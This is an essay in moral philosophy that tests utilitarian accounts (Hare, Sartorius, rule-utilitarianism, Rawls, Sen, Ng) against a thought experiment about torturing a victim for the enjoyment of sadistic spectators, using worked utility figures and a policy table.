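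Hare's two levels don't change the verdict on the guard who can spare the victim a unit of pain by turning away one sadist. A well-brought-up guard would turn the man away, and Hare could praise his character. But by critical thinking he has still made a mistake, even if an admirable one, because the sadist's pleasure outweighs the extra unit of pain.

Bernard Williams objected that nobody can combine the two outlooks. Someone who feels revulsion at torture sees the torture itself as horrible, and cannot also regard his revulsion as a device for increasing satisfaction. Hare answered that a commander in battle can think at once about tactics, the aim of victory and the principles he learned in training. The comparison fits principles that a commander would drop as soon as they stopped helping him win. But an organiser who knew that 700 sadists were coming would have to be just as ready to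 drop his revulsion, and Hare wanted it to be harder to give up than that.

It is also unclear whether critical thinking must count the sadist's desire. Hare argued that if I fully know what I would want in another person's position, I must now want the same thing, equally strongly, for that imagined case. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, replies that I can know I would want to hurt people if I were a sadist without now wanting my imagined sadistic self to get what he wants. He suggests that Hare's principle at least needs qualifying. A qualification might exclude malice from the calculation, but Hare could hardly call the sadist's desire corrupt without relying on the kind of moral intuition he distrusted.

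### Giving the crowd something else to enjoy

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare said that the Romans should have put on "chariot races or football games" instead of gladiator fights, since modern experience shows that these can be just as exciting. Munzer quotes the passage in *Intuition and Security in Moral Philosophy* (1984) and doubts that this argument is enough.

If Hare is right about the excitement, his advice works for a crowd of any size. A race that gives every spectator the same 2 units as the torture beats it by 1,300 units, because the spectators' enjoyment cancels out and only the suffering of the victim and bystanders is left. But if the race is slightly less exciting and gives each spectator 1.9 units, the torture scores higher once the crowd passes 13,000, which is fewer people than the Colosseum held.

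Munzer suspects that football might have appealed to the Romans about as little as lawn bowling appeals to most of us. The organisers could deprive one generation of gladiators so that the next would grow up loving football, but the deprived generation might not care enough about its successors to want this. Changing tastes also takes time and money that people might prefer to spend on something else.

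The more people enjoy torture, the less suffering a utilitarian should be willing to impose on each of them to change their tastes. Suppose that without the change there will be a torture at each of the next 100 festivals, and that after it, races will please the spectators just as much. The change then prevents 130,000 units of suffering. With 1,000 spectators, it is justified if it causes each of them less than 130 units. With 100,000 spectators, it must cause each of them less than 1.3 units.

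Munzer would give the crowd's desire little or no weight because of its object. He thinks we can trust some moral intuitions if they survive a check for bias and ignorance, and that nearly all his readers would find that their intuition against the crowd's desire does. He admits that Hare's rule, "equal preferences count equally", has an advantage, since many people have been just as sure that homosexual desires should be discounted. Hare's rule keeps that prejudice from reducing the weight of the two men's happiness together, though it also counts their neighbours' wish to be rid of them.

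### Why a ban might allow no exceptions

Rolf Sartorius, an act-utilitarian, argued that an absolute prohibition can be justified even when some of the acts it forbids would do good. If nobody can reliably tell which acts those are, people who try to make exceptions will do more harm than people who make none.

Suppose magistrates receive 2,000 proposals for games. Twenty would raise the total by 100 units each, and the other 1,980 would lower it by 100 each. The magistrates judge correctly 95 per cent of the time, so they approve 19 of the good proposals and 99 of the bad ones, which lowers the total by 8,000. They would do better to refuse every proposal without judging it individually, because the total would then stay the same.

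This is a strong argument for a firm ban, and it doesn't assume that the magistrates are stupid or corrupt. But it works only while few of the proposed tortures would raise the total. At this level of accuracy, with gains and losses of equal size, refusing everything is best as long as fewer than one proposal in twenty would do so. If sadists became so common that half the proposals would raise the total, the magistrates would add 90,000 units by judging each case. Victims would then lose the ban's protection because other people had become crueller.

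An organiser might also ask why he should obey the ban when he is certain that his games are an exception. Sartorius answered that society has good reason to enforce such a rule with sanctions, and sanctions change the consequences of breaking it. With 700 sadists the games score +100, but if the organiser will lose 200 units by going to prison, they score −100. Even a strict act-utilitarian then has a reason to cancel them. With 10,000 sadists, however, the games score +18,700, and one man seems unlikely to lose that much by going to prison. The law could punish the spectators too, but no punishment will deter people who expect to keep their games secret.

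### Rules for a hundred towns

Rule-utilitarians go further and make the rule the test of whether an act is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* quotes an early statement of this view by George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that moral rules should be designed to benefit humanity, but that people should then act on the rules themselves. Harsanyi held that an act is right if it conforms to the rule that would produce the most utility if everyone followed it in every situation of that type. He thought only this version of utilitarianism could explain why people have rights that nobody may violate for expediency, "barring extreme emergencies".

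To test this, imagine an empire of a hundred towns, each with one victim and 300 bystanders. Ninety of the towns have 600 sadists each, and the other ten have 700 each. The table shows the total for the whole empire under four policies, first with each sadist gaining 2 units and then with each gaining 3.

| Policy | Each sadist gains 2 | Each sadist gains 3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ban the games everywhere | 0 | 0 |
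| Allow them everywhere | −8,000 | +53,000 |
| Allow them only with more than 650 sadists | +1,000 | +8,000 |
| The same, but 30 other towns lie about their numbers | −2,000 | +23,000 |

If everyone followed the rules perfectly, the best policy in the middle column would be to allow the games wherever there were more than 650 sadists. That policy gives the same verdict in every town as judging each torture separately. Hare made the general point that rule-utilitarianism with rules of unlimited detail is practically equivalent to act-utilitarianism.

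The rule-utilitarian can justify a plain ban only by considering how people would really behave if they accepted a rule. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* raises the same question about whole moral theories. A theory that requires everyone always to produce the best consequences may not have the best consequences if people accept it, because that depends partly on what accepting it would lead them to do. In the empire, accepting the rule with an exception leads 30 towns to lie, so the ban is the best realistic policy.

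Unlike Hare and Sartorius, the rule-utilitarian can therefore say that the torture is wrong even in a town that really has 700 sadists, and where everyone knows it. But in the last column, where sadists get 50% more enjoyment, the ban is the worst of the four policies. The victim in one town may therefore have a right not to face the lions only because spectators in the other 99 towns gain 2 units from such things rather than 3, and he could fairly object that his right shouldn't depend on their feelings.

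### The victim's own complaint

A simpler explanation is that the organisers wrong the man by having lions maul him for entertainment, and would wrong him just as much if nobody enjoyed it or minded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Torture* reports the general view that torture is partly defined as the deliberate infliction of extreme suffering and is wrong for that reason, which doesn't depend on the audience's feelings.

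In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls held that satisfactions people can get only by violating justice have no value, so they cannot outweigh anyone's claim to just treatment. This excludes the spectators' enjoyment because providing it requires an injustice, and not because of their motives. If the organisers hire actors and a make-up artist to fake the show, Harsanyi's exclusion still counts against it. But nobody has to suffer an injustice for the crowd to enjoy the fake show, so on Rawls's principle the pleasure counts and the show keeps its original +900. Rawls's principle also excludes the innkeepers' profits from the real games, which Harsanyi's exclusion left in.

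The bystanders' distress then has a more natural role as a response to the wrong, and the act can be wrong without it. Most of them would say they are horrified because the man is suffering a terrible wrong, and on this view they are right.

Sen (1979), in *Utilitarianism and Welfarism*, criticises utilitarianism for its welfarism, the view that the goodness of an outcome depends only on how well off people are in it. He does not dispute that we may judge acts by their consequences. One of his examples compares a torture with a tax that yields the same utility numbers.

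Suppose a tax lowers a rich man's happiness by 50 units and raises that of forty poor people by 2 units each. Now suppose instead that there is no tax, but the same forty people are sadists who watch the rich man undergo a fairly mild torture. He again loses 50 units, and they each gain 2. Both options total +30, and each person is exactly as well off in one as in the other, so a welfarist must judge the two outcomes equally good.

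Adding up the numbers differently doesn't help. We could give extra weight to the worst off, or ignore small gains when someone else's loss is large, but any such rule treats the tax and the torture alike because the numbers are the same in both cases. To prefer the tax, we have to change the numbers, as Feldman does by discounting unworthy pleasures, or admit that something besides well-being matters. Torture usually frightens people in a way that taxes don't, but a welfarist can't use this to separate the two cases because the numbers already include any fear.

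Ng argues for accepting the result. He starts from the claim that nothing would matter in a world where no being could ever feel happy or miserable. If something could matter without affecting anyone's feelings, he argues, it could also matter in that world, so only effects on feelings matter in the end. The starting claim is hard to deny, but the conclusion does not follow. Torture requires a victim who can suffer, so it could not happen in the world Ng describes. In a world where people do suffer, it may still matter whether someone lost 50 units to a tax collector or a torturer.

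### What the right rests on and when it gives way

Utilitarians can fairly ask what the victim's right is based on. Ng suggests asking "why?" of any supposed right until its defender runs out of answers, and expects most people to end up talking about welfare. He points out that we think it wrong to kick an animal for no reason but not to kick a rock, because only the animal feels pain. Where rights conflict, as when an Australian radio station had to weigh a broadcaster's free speech against his racist remarks, he thinks only the damage to welfare can settle the conflict consistently. He doubts that Rawls could say which liberties are basic without relying on utility or simply asserting a right.

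The defender of the right can accept much of this. Torture is wrong partly because it hurts, and a being that felt nothing would not need a right against it. But this shows only that the victim's welfare matters to his right, not that the spectators' enjoyment can justify what they do to him. If Ng keeps asking why, the defender can answer that nobody may use a man's agony as entertainment, and give no further reason. The utilitarian must also rely on a claim he can't justify further, that every pleasure counts, and many people will find that claim less secure.

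Ng's strongest challenge concerns disasters. He imagines the Devil offering everyone ten extra years of life in exchange for becoming sterile. If everyone has a right to accept, and does, humanity dies out. Ng thinks nobody should uphold the right to make contracts in that case, and that anyone who agrees with him has admitted that this right was never independent of welfare.

The same question arises when torturing a suspect might lead an interrogator to a nuclear device in Manhattan. European human rights law treats the right not to be tortured as absolute. According to *A Utilitarian Account of Article 3 ECHR*, nearly all philosophical accounts of that right are based on duties rather than consequences. The entry on torture in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for another position, that an act can be wrong in itself but justified if it prevents a much greater evil.

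Someone who takes this position needs his own threshold for how many lives saved would justify torturing the suspect, and any exact number will look arbitrary. But the threshold counts lives saved from a bomb, and he can consistently hold that no amount of enjoyment could meet it. Ng would call this illogical, since a right that depends on any outcomes is not independent of them. That is true, but a right can depend on some outcomes, such as lives saved, and not on others, such as enjoyment.

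The position is harder to hold if the crowd would suffer without the games. Suppose each of 10,000 spectators craves the torture so badly that missing it would cause him as much agony as the lions cause the victim. If the right gives way to save thousands of people from a bomb, it seems it should give way here too. The defender can answer that nobody has a claim to be relieved by watching an innocent man suffer. But then he also has to decide whether the people of Manhattan would have a claim to safety if the only way to find the bomb were to torture someone who had nothing to do with it.
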